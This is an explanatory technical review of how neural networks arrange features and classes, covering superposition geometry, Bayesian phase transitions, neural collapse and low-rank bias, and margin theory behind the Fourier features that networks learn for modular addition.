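Chen and colleagues compared training with Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability. It starts from a prior, here a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and then raises the probability of weights that fit the data well. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. The total probability of a region of weights depends on how low the loss gets there and also on how many nearby settings are almost as good. The *free energy* of a region measures this, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. For large numbers of training examples n, it is approximately

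free energy ≈ nL + λ log n + c

L is the loss at the best point of the region, and c is a constant that Chen and colleagues estimate from the prior. λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures complexity. For the pentagon and the hexagon, it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights or biases raises the loss. A network with six features has 12 weights and 6 biases. In the hexagon, only a rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 directions count and λ is 8.5. In the simplest version of the pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can also vary as long as its output stays at zero, so 14 directions count and λ is 7.

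The hexagon's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.0206 per example. Its greater complexity adds a penalty of 1.5 log n, and the prior adds another 2.75 because the hexagon's weights are larger. With 100 examples, the advantage is 2.1 and the total penalty is 9.7, so the pentagon is more probable. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 20.6 and the penalty is 13.1, so the hexagon is more probable. According to the formula, the switch happens at 601 examples.

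To test this, Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the posterior for different values of n and counted the corners of each sampled arrangement. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees well with the prediction, but the agreement depends on the constant. Without the prior's contribution, the formula would put the switch at about 445 examples, and they acknowledge that its constants are not well understood. They also warn against trusting the comparison below 400 examples, where many samples do not resemble any known polygon. With 4,000 examples, the sampling failed because most runs began in the pentagon region and rarely left it.

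On this account, we should expect the solution with the lowest loss only when there is enough data. With 300 examples, Bayesian learning would mostly produce pentagons even if it searched the weights perfectly. Gradient descent is a different process, and Chen and colleagues propose only that its jumps have Bayesian counterparts. Most of the jumps they observed were consistent with this idea, though the analysis was inconclusive for two of them. Not every Bayesian transition has a matching jump in training. With 1,000 examples, the hexagon is more probable under the theory, but training did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

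### Why the fractions are exact

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why dimensionalities cluster at particular fractions. It analyses the matrix WWᵀ, which depends on all the feature directions together but not on their order. Like any symmetric matrix, WWᵀ divides the hidden space into perpendicular subspaces, called eigenspaces, and stretches each by its own factor, the eigenvalue. In the paper's example, a network stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle and heads and tails as an antipodal pair at right angles to it, forming a triangular bipyramid. The triangle's plane has an eigenvalue of 3/2 and the pair's line has an eigenvalue of 2. A feature of length 1 that lies entirely in one eigenspace has a dimensionality of 1 divided by the eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair.

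Ivanov and colleagues prove that if a network uses its full capacity, meaning that its features' dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden dimensions, each feature must lie in a single eigenspace. The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, a set of directions that covers the subspace evenly. They also classify the possible symmetric arrangements, which include all the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found. Ivanov and colleagues observe that trained toy models use their full capacity, but the theorem does not establish that training must lead to full capacity or that a network at full capacity has the lowest loss.

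Full capacity also allows more than one geometry. Five directions in three dimensions can spread out like the ribs of a half-open umbrella. All five then lie in one eigenspace, and each has a dimensionality of 3/5, the value missing from Elhage and colleagues' networks. Neighbouring ribs have a positive overlap of 0.54, whereas the triangular bipyramid has no positive overlaps and perfectly reproduces every input with a single active feature. The loss is needed to explain why the bipyramid appears and the umbrella does not.

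### Distance from the theoretical floor

The Thomson analogy might suggest testing larger networks by measuring how little their features overlap. The floor that Cowsik and colleagues used for the noise also limits the average squared interference between two features. For F features in d dimensions, with a linear readout that recovers each one at its correct strength, this floor is

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

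The floor on interference is 1/4 for three features in two dimensions, and the triangle reaches it exactly. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that closeness to the floor is weak evidence of what a network has learned. They divide the least interference that a set of directions allows by the floor, so a ratio of 1 means the set reaches it. Random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005 in all seven comparisons, which had 4.5 to 85 times as many features as dimensions.

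A quantity called leverage explains why. If a feature has leverage h, the best linear readout of that feature picks up a total squared interference of 1/h − 1 from the others. The leverages always add up to d, and the ratio is 1 exactly when they are all equal. In a wide layer, random directions have nearly equal leverages even without training. Leverage also gives a short proof of the result about eigenspaces. A feature's dimensionality cannot exceed its leverage, and the two are equal only if the feature lies in a single eigenspace. The dimensionalities can therefore add up to d only if each feature lies in a single eigenspace.

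Random directions fall much further short of the optimum when there are few features per dimension, which is where the toy models show regular shapes. Sixty random directions in 30 dimensions would have an average dimensionality of about 0.34, well below the 0.5 of antipodal pairs. With 400 random directions, the average would be about 0.070, close to the maximum of 0.075. A regular shape in a network with few features per dimension is therefore much stronger evidence of learned structure than near-optimal geometry in a network with many.

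Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 published matrices of feature directions. Most came from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a language model's activations into many features. All 40 scored worse than random directions, with ratios between 1.006 and 1.20. Sparse autoencoders trained on a real model had higher ratios than those trained in the same way on a copy with random weights, where the ratios were between 1.004 and 1.007 in all ten layers tested. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess interference reflects what the language model has learned.

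A ratio above 1 need not mean that training has failed, because the floor treats positive and negative overlaps alike. The umbrella reaches the floor and the triangular bipyramid is 5% above it, yet the bipyramid suits a network with a ReLU better. The training objective can affect the ratio much more. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, varying the loss, the width, the number of features and the sparsity. Networks trained on the squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, while those trained with an L⁴ loss, which uses the fourth power of the error, stayed at 1.0002. A ratio of 18 or more means that some features have leverage far below the average, as they would if a network stored some features well and others poorly.

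## Do classifiers arrange their classes in the optimal way?

Image classifiers are far larger than these toy models, but late in training they arrange their classes in some of the same shapes. A classifier sorts images into K classes. Its earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called the last-layer features, and its last layer has one weight vector per class. A class's score is the dot product of its weight vector with the features, plus a bias, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the score of the right class rises above the others. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

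Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase and found a pattern they called neural collapse. The features of all training images in a class converge towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common average, become equal in length and separated by equal angles. Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

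### The most evenly spread arrangement

Equally long vectors with equal angles, spread as widely as possible, point to the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. To find the angle, we add K vectors of length 1. The squared length of their sum is K plus the sum of the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). In a simplex every pair has exactly this cosine, so no other arrangement keeps its closest pair further apart.

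For three classes the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For ten it is −1/9, or about 96 degrees, and for 1,000 it is about −0.001, an angle barely larger than 90 degrees. A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions.

### Treating the features as free variables

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), by Mixon, Parshall and Pi, introduced a simplified model whose optimum can be calculated. A large enough network can give its training images almost any features, so the model leaves out every layer except the last. Training then adjusts the features of each image directly, as if they were weights.

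Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added weight decay on the features, weight vectors and biases to the cross-entropy loss. They proved that if the classes have equal numbers of images and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, every global optimum is a fully collapsed simplex.

With one image per class and no biases, a symmetry argument shows why the simplex is optimal. Let Z be the table of scores, with a row for each class and a column for each image. Z is the product of the weight matrix and the feature matrix, and weight decay penalizes the sum of their squared entries. For a given Z, the smallest possible value of that sum is twice the sum of Z's singular values, the factors by which Z stretches its principal directions. Both this smallest penalty and the cross-entropy loss are convex in Z, so the total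 loss of an average of several tables is never higher than the average of their total losses. Renaming the classes doesn't change the total loss, so averaging an optimal table over all possible renamings gives another optimal table. The averaged table has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, and once weight decay has removed any part common to all scores, this is the table of a simplex.

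Zhu and colleagues also proved that the loss landscape has no bad local minima if there are more dimensions than classes. At every critical point other than a simplex, the loss curves downward in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely doesn't get stuck there. The linear autoencoder has a similar landscape, and the free-features model is also a two-layer linear network, with a different loss.

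### How closely trained networks match

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured how much the class means varied in length, how far the cosines were from −1/(K − 1), and how much the features varied within a class compared with between classes. All three measures fell towards zero during training. The variation within classes kept shrinking long after the networks had fitted almost every training image.

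A wide layer produces part of this match by default. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and subtracting their average turns them into a rough simplex, with cosines typically within about 0.04 of −0.11. Papyan and colleagues centre the class means in this way. They don't centre the weight vectors, which are a stricter test because random ones would have cosines around 0. The shrinking of each class to a single point is stronger evidence still, because random class means would not produce it.

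Zhu and colleagues tested the free-features model more directly. They trained an 18-layer image network on two datasets with stochastic gradient descent, with Adam (a common variant that adapts its step sizes) and with a quasi-Newton method. All three methods produced neural collapse, as a landscape without bad minima would suggest. They then gave the images random labels, and networks wide enough to memorise them collapsed too, which supports the assumption that the inputs hardly constrain the features. Finally, they fixed the last layer as a simplex and trained only the other layers, which gave the same accuracy as training the last layer too.

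The prediction concerns only the training images. All three algorithms produced collapsed networks, but the networks' accuracy on new images differed clearly. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, training beyond the point of zero error raised test accuracy in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, but lowered it for two of the three networks on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images did not carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse went with worse test performance.

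### More classes than dimensions

If K is greater than the number of dimensions plus one, the classes cannot form a simplex. This is common in language models, where each possible next word or word fragment is a class. The problem is then to spread many points over a sphere, as in the Thomson problem. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) argues that the classes form a Grassmannian frame, a generalisation of the simplex that exists for any number of classes and dimensions.

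In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) describe the optimal arrangement as the one that maximizes the smallest margin separating any class from all the others at once. They prove this for fixed-length features, under some conditions on the numbers of classes and dimensions, and report the same pattern in practical networks. In two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular polygon, so with ten classes, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex.

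### Why several layers favour fewer directions

Other researchers also found signs of collapse in earlier layers, which led to models with several weight matrices after the free features. Proofs for special cases, such as two classes, again showed that collapse was optimal. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) showed in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that collapse is no longer optimal with more classes and layers.

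This happens because of how weight decay adds up over a chain of matrices. Suppose that the scores are the product of M matrices, counting the features as one of them, with no ReLUs in between. The sum of squared weights needed to stretch a direction by a factor s is smallest when each matrix stretches it by the Mth root of s, and it is then M·s^(2/M). With two matrices this is 2s, which is proportional to s. With many matrices, s^(2/M) is close to 1 whatever the value of s, so a strong direction adds little more to the sum than a weak one. The sum is then smaller with fewer, stronger directions. The number of directions that a matrix uses is its rank, so weight decay creates a bias towards low rank.

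The table below gives the smallest sum of squared weights needed for a margin of 1 on ten classes with one image each, for three arrangements of the classes. The first is a simplex, which uses nine directions. The other two have lower rank. One puts the classes in five antipodal pairs at right angles to one another, and the other puts them at the corners of a regular decagon in a plane.

| Weight matrices after the features | Simplex (rank 9) | Five antipodal pairs (rank 5) | Decagon (rank 2) |
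|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 104.7 |
| 2 | 27 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 28.3 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 45 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 5 | 54 | 37.8 | 35.6 |

When weight decay is very weak, the arrangement that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights has the lowest loss. The simplex is that arrangement only in the first row. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) saw antipodal pairs of this kind in their experiments. They used these pairs to prove that, with the cross-entropy loss, the simplex is not the global optimum for two weight matrices and six or more classes, or for three or more weight matrices and four or more classes. The symmetry argument fails here because the penalty is not convex in the scores when M is above 2.

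Súkeník and colleagues worked with squared error and with ReLUs between the layers, and their better solution is more intricate. For ten classes, they take five items and assign each class one of the ten possible pairs. The middle layers need only five directions, one per item, and each class activates the two directions of its pair. Before the last weight matrix, each unit in a ReLU layer corresponds to a pair and is active only for classes that share no item with that pair. This makes the features of the ten classes independent again, so the last matrix can separate them. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one when there are at least six classes and four layers, or at least ten classes and three layers. They also proved that all images of a class still share the same last-layer features at the optimum, so this part of neural collapse still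 holds.

### What the trained networks did

In ten runs of the model with four layers and ten classes, gradient descent reached a lower loss than any collapsed solution could. The middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8, whereas the collapsed solution has rank 10. A few runs converged to the constructed solution, up to the symmetries of the problem.

Súkeník and colleagues then attached several plain layers to a standard image network, ResNet-20, and trained the whole network with ordinary weight decay. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the middle layer of a five-layer head had rank 8 or 9. On handwritten digits, the ranks were between 5 and 7, and gradient descent again found the constructed solution. The weight decay was 0.08 for the photographs and 0.04 for the digits, far above the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used for both datasets. With the photographs, the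 rank fell below ten only when weight decay was high. Real networks can therefore depart from the simplex in the predicted direction, but these experiments do not show that they do so when trained with usual settings.

Width had the opposite effect to weight decay. In the free-features model, wider networks were more likely to end in the collapsed solution, even though its loss is higher. Garrod and Keating explain part of this by proving that with weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions remain critical points at which the loss does not curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can get stuck there. They also showed that in wide networks, the set of weights that produces the simplex has more dimensions than the set for any low-rank alternative. This makes it plausible that training ends at the simplex more often, but the dimension of a set doesn't measure the size of its basin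 of attraction.

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed the training dynamics without weight decay. The low-rank bias remains, because gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends towards solutions with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. The simplex is still a local optimum under the conditions of Garrod and Keating's theorem, but not the global one. In the limit of infinite depth, the best of the symmetric arrangements they analysed is a regular polygon, as if the network had only two dimensions.

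Their explanation for the effect of width concerns the start of training. For a special choice of starting weights, each singular value a of the scores initially grows at a rate of about a^(2L/(L+1)), where L is the number of weight matrices after the features. With L = 1, all the singular values grow by the same percentage at first. With L = 3, the rate is a^1.5, so a singular value four times as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and small early differences grow and lead to a low-rank solution. In wide networks with small random starting weights, however, the scores initially move approximately in the direction of the simplex, and the wider the network, the closer the match. The singular values then start out nearly equal, so there is little difference to amplify and training can settle in the collapsed solution.

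Garrod and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 networks with a plain ReLU head. The rank of the average scores fell as the head became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. Depth had a stronger effect on digits than on photographs. Among 45 networks trained on digits, those with lower rank tended to be less accurate on new images. Garrod and colleagues suggest that a low-rank solution lowers the training loss by making the network more confident, but separates the classes less well.

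### Networks with skip connections

Depth has the opposite effect in residual networks and transformers, where skip connections let each block of layers add to its input instead of replacing it. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the global optima of such networks, with layers that rescale the features to a fixed length, approach collapse as blocks are added. In their experiments, deeper image networks also collapsed more.

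If each of L blocks has one weight matrix and makes 1/L of the required change to the features, each block needs weights of order 1/L, and the squared weights of all the blocks add up to about 1/L. In a very deep network, this sum is almost zero, so only the weight decay on the last layer matters. The problem then reduces to the free-features model with a single weight matrix, for which the simplex is optimal. If each block contains two matrices, each matrix needs weights of order 1/√L, so the sum no longer shrinks with depth. This is probably why the theorem for that case requires weight decay to become weaker as depth grows.

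The theorem covers the global optimum and doesn't establish that training reaches it. It could still explain why Papyan and colleagues found collapse so widely, since two of their three families of architecture have connections that carry a layer's output past later layers. Garrod and colleagues point out that the third family, VGG, has no such connections and showed the weakest convergence to the simplex.

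## Why does margin theory predict Fourier features in modular addition?

With weak weight decay, the best arrangement of a classifier's classes is the one that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. In modular addition, the classes are the possible answers to a sum, and the same principle determines the form of every neuron in the network.

### Adding with cosines

In addition modulo a prime p, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each of the p possible remainders is a class.

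Cosines can solve this task because they wrap around too. Choose a whole number k between 1 and p − 1, the frequency, and give each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, and here that happens only for the right answer. Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, so there are (p − 1)/2 different ones. With p = 5 there are two, and for 3 + 4 they give these scores:

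| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each of the two frequencies alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.69 over the best wrong answer. The wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other, so all the wrong answers tie when the scores are added. The right answer then leads by 2.5, or 1.25 per frequency.

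In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues inspected the weights of a small transformer trained on modular addition and reported that it had learned an algorithm of this kind. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why training produces this algorithm when others would also work, such as storing the whole addition table with two neurons for every pair of inputs.

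### Measuring the margin fairly

Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. For inputs a and b, it adds

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of each answer c. The margin of the network is the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer on any input.

Doubling every weight in this network multiplies all its scores, and therefore its margin, by 8. Networks whose scores grow as a fixed power of the scale of their weights are called homogeneous, and the power, here 3, is their order. Since scaling up the weights is enough to increase the margin, a fair comparison uses the normalised margin, the margin after the weights are rescaled to a total size of 1.

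The result depends on how we measure the total size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm instead of the sum of squares from ordinary weight decay. To compute this norm, they cube the ordinary length of each neuron's vector of 3p weights, add the cubes over all neurons and take the cube root.

A neuron that is s times as long contributes s³ times as much to every score. The L2,3 norm adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, so replacing one neuron with 100 smaller copies that together contribute the same amount leaves the norm unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which the same replacement multiplies by about 4.6. It therefore favours a few large neurons, whereas the proof needs a norm that doesn't depend on how many neurons share the contribution.

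### From the loss to the margin

Training minimises a loss, so the theory also has to connect the loss to the margin. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that if the cross-entropy loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the normalised margin of the global optimum approaches the largest possible value as the penalty's strength λ goes to zero. The theorem holds for any norm used to measure that size, and for any homogeneous network that can classify all the training data correctly.

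Suppose a network of order 3 has size R and normalised margin γ. Its loss is then roughly

exp(−γR³) + λRʳ

where r is the power of the size that the penalty uses. When λ is small, large weights cost little, so R is large at the optimum. The first term then depends very strongly on γ. If R³ is 10, a network with γ = 1 has a first term about 2.7 times smaller than a network with γ = 0.9. If R³ is 100, it is about 22,000 times smaller.

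This theorem describes optima and doesn't show whether training reaches one. Other results are about training itself, mostly without any penalty. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes trained by gradient descent with very small steps. The weights keep growing, because larger weights always reduce the loss further, but their direction converges to the max-margin direction.

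Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this to homogeneous networks of any depth. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the best solution. The process is slow. In a network of order 3, the size of the weights grows only as the cube root of the logarithm of the training time. When Lyu and Li trained networks on handwritten digits, the normalised margin kept rising, and rose much faster when they increased the learning rate as the loss fell.

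Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient descent with very small steps always finds the global optimum of the margin problem in fully connected linear networks, provided it first classifies all the data correctly. In two-layer ReLU networks, however, it may converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum, and for some datasets it does so with positive probability from a random start.

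A small example shows how this can happen. Take two data points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), which belong to the same class, and a network with two ReLU neurons. Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both points and the second on neither. The second neuron gets no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without limit and ends up pointing along (0, 1), between the two points. To reach a margin of 1 this way, the network needs squared weights that add up to 8. With one neuron pointing at each data point, it would need only about 3.9. Shifting even a little of the output from the first neuron to the second would improve the margin, but gradient descent never does this because the second neuron is inactive.

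Very wide networks may avoid this trap. Assuming that training converges, Chizat and Bach (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach the global maximum margin if their starting neurons cover every direction. The theorem does not apply to the modular addition network, because the proof relies on a property of networks of order 2 and the squared neurons give this network order 3.

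Lyu and Li's theorem covers smooth networks with squared neurons, but its margin problem uses the L2 norm of the weights instead of the L2,3 norm. So for the network that Morwani and colleagues study, theory establishes what the best weights are when the penalty is very weak, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds them.

### A certificate for the best network

To prove that a network has the largest margin, we would have to compare it with every other network. Morwani and colleagues avoid this by finding a *certificate pair*, which consists of a network and a way of weighting the data points. The pair must meet two conditions:

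1. The weighting puts weight only on data points where the network has its smallest margin.
2. No other network of the same size has a higher average margin under that weighting.

Any competing network's smallest margin is at most its average margin. By the second condition, that average is at most our network's average, which by the first condition equals our network's smallest margin. So no competing network can have a larger smallest margin than ours.

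If another network has the same margin as ours, every step in the argument above must be an equality, so that network must also maximize the average margin under the weighting. One certificate pair is therefore enough to determine the form of every max-margin network.

In modular addition, no pair of inputs is special, so Morwani and colleagues guess that the right weighting treats all p² pairs equally. They then look for the networks with the highest average margin. Which wrong answer scores highest depends on the whole network, so the margin isn't a sum of separate contributions from each neuron. They therefore replace the highest wrong score with the average of all the wrong scores, which gives a quantity that is such a sum. This quantity is never smaller than the true margin, and equals it when all the wrong answers have the same score.

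The problem then reduces to finding the best single neuron. A neuron of length s contributes s³ times as much to the average margin as it would at length 1, and the L2,3 norm constraint limits the sum of these cubes to 1. A network's average margin can therefore be no higher than that of the best neuron of length 1. It reaches this limit only if every neuron is a rescaled best neuron and the cubes add up to 1.

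### Why each neuron uses one frequency

The square in the neuron's output expands to u_a² + v_b² + 2u_a v_b. The first term depends only on a, and for a given a, each answer is right for exactly one value of b, so on average this term contributes equally to right and wrong answers. The same holds for the second term, so only the product 2u_a v_b w_c can separate right answers from wrong ones.

Any list of p numbers is a constant plus a sum of cosine waves, one for each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted. The constants make no difference to the average margin, and when we average over all a and b, products of waves with different frequencies cancel. What remains is

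4/((p − 1)p²) × Σⱼ UⱼVⱼWⱼ cos(αⱼ + βⱼ − δⱼ)

Uⱼ, Vⱼ and Wⱼ are the magnitudes of the three lists' Fourier coefficients at frequency j, and αⱼ, βⱼ and δⱼ are their phases. Changing a phase doesn't change the neuron's length, so the best neuron has αⱼ + βⱼ = δⱼ, which makes every cosine equal to 1.

The strengths do affect the length. A neuron of length 1 has a fixed budget of squared strength to spend across the three lists and all the frequencies, but it earns the product of three strengths. Suppose it divides the budget evenly over k frequencies. Each strength shrinks by a factor of k^(−1/2), so each product shrinks by k^(−3/2). There are k products, so the total changes by a factor of

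k × k^(−3/2) = k^(−1/2)

A neuron that splits its budget equally between two frequencies contributes about 71% as much as the best neuron, and one that splits it equally among four contributes half as much. With p = 71 there are 35 frequencies, and a neuron that used them all equally would contribute only 17%. An uneven split is also worse than using one frequency, so the best neuron puts its whole budget into one, with equal strengths in u, v and w. All three lists are then cosine waves of the same frequency.

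This best neuron also gives the value of the maximum margin:

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

For p = 71, this margin is about 0.00046. It is small only because the network's total size is fixed at 1. Multiplying all the weights by 28 raises it to about 10.

### Why the network uses every frequency

A single neuron does equally well with any frequency, so the average margin gives no reason to prefer one frequency or to use more than one. The reason to use more than one comes from the worst case, because the average margin equals the true margin only if all the wrong answers tie on every input.

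If p = 71 and every neuron uses frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by one, score cos(2π/71), or about 0.996. The average wrong answer scores slightly below zero, so the average margin is large, but the true normalised margin is about 260 times smaller than the maximum. Switching every neuron to another frequency doesn't help, because that only changes which wrong answers come second.

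As in the example with p = 5, the wrong answers all get the same score when the network weights every frequency equally. Morwani and colleagues prove that a max-margin network must do this. In such a network, each pair of inputs gives every wrong answer the same score and the right answer a score higher by a fixed amount. Written as a sum of waves, this pattern contains every frequency in equal amounts. Each neuron supplies only one frequency, so the network needs at least one neuron for each. The argument also implies that the cubed lengths of the neurons have the same sum at every frequency.

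It remains to show that such a network exists. A neuron cannot compute cos(a + b − c) directly because it receives a and b separately. However, trigonometry turns this cosine into a sum of four products such as cos(a)cos(b)cos(c), with every angle scaled by the frequency. Two neurons can compute each product, because

(cos a + cos b)² cos c − (cos a − cos b)² cos c = 4 cos a cos b cos c

This construction therefore uses eight neurons for each frequency and 4(p − 1) in total, which is 280 when p = 71. The theorem holds for networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons.

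We can use the same measure to compare the Fourier network with one that stores the addition table. For p = 71, a table network whose nonzero weights all have equal size has a normalised margin of about 0.000076, roughly a sixth of the maximum. It also needs 2p² = 10,082 neurons.

### What the trained networks learned

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons for p = 71. They used 40,000 steps of gradient descent and doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to offset the shrinking gradient. One network had squared neurons and an L2,3 penalty, as in the theorem, and the other had ReLU neurons and an ordinary L2 penalty. For each neuron, they measured what share of the power (squared strength) of its input weights lay in its strongest frequency.

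| | Squared neurons, L2,3 penalty | ReLU neurons, L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of power in the strongest frequency | almost exactly 1 | around 0.9 |
| Spread of neurons over the frequencies | close to uniform | close to uniform |
| Theorem covers this network | yes | no |

At random initialisation, these shares were widely scattered. The normalised margin of the network with squared neurons also rose to the predicted maximum. In this case, the prediction holds for both the quantity that training optimises and the structure of the weights. The agreement is strong evidence because the theorem gives the margin's maximum value in advance, with no parameters to fit.

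The ReLU network has the predicted structure only approximately. This is some evidence that the explanation carries over to more common networks, but the proof depends on expanding a square and on the L2,3 norm. The best ReLU network might therefore use slightly impure waves, so a share of 0.9 need not mean that training fell short. The proof also does not show that the best network under ordinary weight decay uses every frequency, since a network with fewer frequencies can work with fewer neurons.

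Morwani and colleagues argue that training doesn't reach solutions like the stored table because such solutions have lower margins. These experiments can't test that for the table itself, because 500 neurons are too few to store it. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain every pair of inputs, so it doesn't explain how a network trained on only some of the pairs learns to answer the rest.

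### Parity and longer sums

Morwani and colleagues apply the same method to other finite groups and to a task called sparse parity. In sparse parity, the input is n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network must learn which k. Each neuron raises a weighted sum of the inputs to the power k, and the penalty uses the L2,k+1 norm, which is computed from the sum of the neurons' lengths, each raised to the power k + 1.

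When we expand the power and average over all inputs, only the term that contains all k relevant inputs correlates with the answer. A neuron's average margin is therefore proportional to the product of its k relevant input weights and its output strength. As with the Fourier strengths, a product of numbers with a fixed sum of squares is largest when they are all equal, so the best neurons have weights of equal size on the relevant inputs and zero weight on the others. With n = 10 and k = 4, the maximum margin is about 0.61. Morwani and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network on this task, and it learned the predicted weights and approached the predicted margin.

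Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the modular addition theorem to sums of k numbers. They again use neurons that raise a sum to the power k, and the L2,k+1 norm. In a max-margin network, each neuron still uses a single frequency, and the network still uses all of them. The maximum margin is

γ* = 2(k!) / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) (p − 1) p^((k−1)/2))

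For k = 2, this reduces to the earlier formula. Their construction uses 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, a count that quadruples with each extra number in the sum, although they note that fewer may be enough.

One experiment tested the theorem on sums of four numbers with p = 47, using exactly the 2,944 neurons that the construction requires. The training set contained half of the roughly 4.9 million possible inputs. Nearly all the power in each trained neuron lay in one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. This result goes a little beyond the theorem, which assumes that the training data include every input.

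Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on such sums and found two-dimensional cosine waves in the attention weights, which determine how strongly the network combines information from different input positions. These waves resemble the theoretical solution, but no one has proved that they are the max-margin weights of a transformer.

They also found that grokking, in which a network answers unseen examples correctly only long after fitting its training data, became weaker as the sums got longer. They consider this consistent with their theory because longer sums need more neurons. However, they lowered p as k increased, from 97 for two numbers to 5 for five, to keep the datasets roughly the same size. The datasets still ranged from about 3,000 to 30,000 inputs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of longer sums from the effects of a smaller p and a different amount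 of data.

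## Where do networks trained on modular addition depart from the prediction?

The max-margin theorem predicts that a network trained to add modulo p will use every frequency, but the transformer whose Fourier features the theory was meant to explain used only a few.

### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on addition modulo 113. The network looks up an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers, for each input. An attention layer combines the two embeddings, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, making 40,000 passes through them with strong weight decay.

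With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, but only six had substantial strength in the embeddings, and the later layers used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth, so the part of the scores that the sum left out was slightly harmful.

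Nothing in the task favours these five frequencies. Multiplying a, b and c by the same nonzero number modulo 113 keeps every correct sum correct but changes the frequencies of the waves. Multiplying by 2, for example, turns the five frequencies into 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, which must work equally well. The starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every input, so the frequencies a run ends with depend only on the random draw of those weights and the random selection of training pairs.

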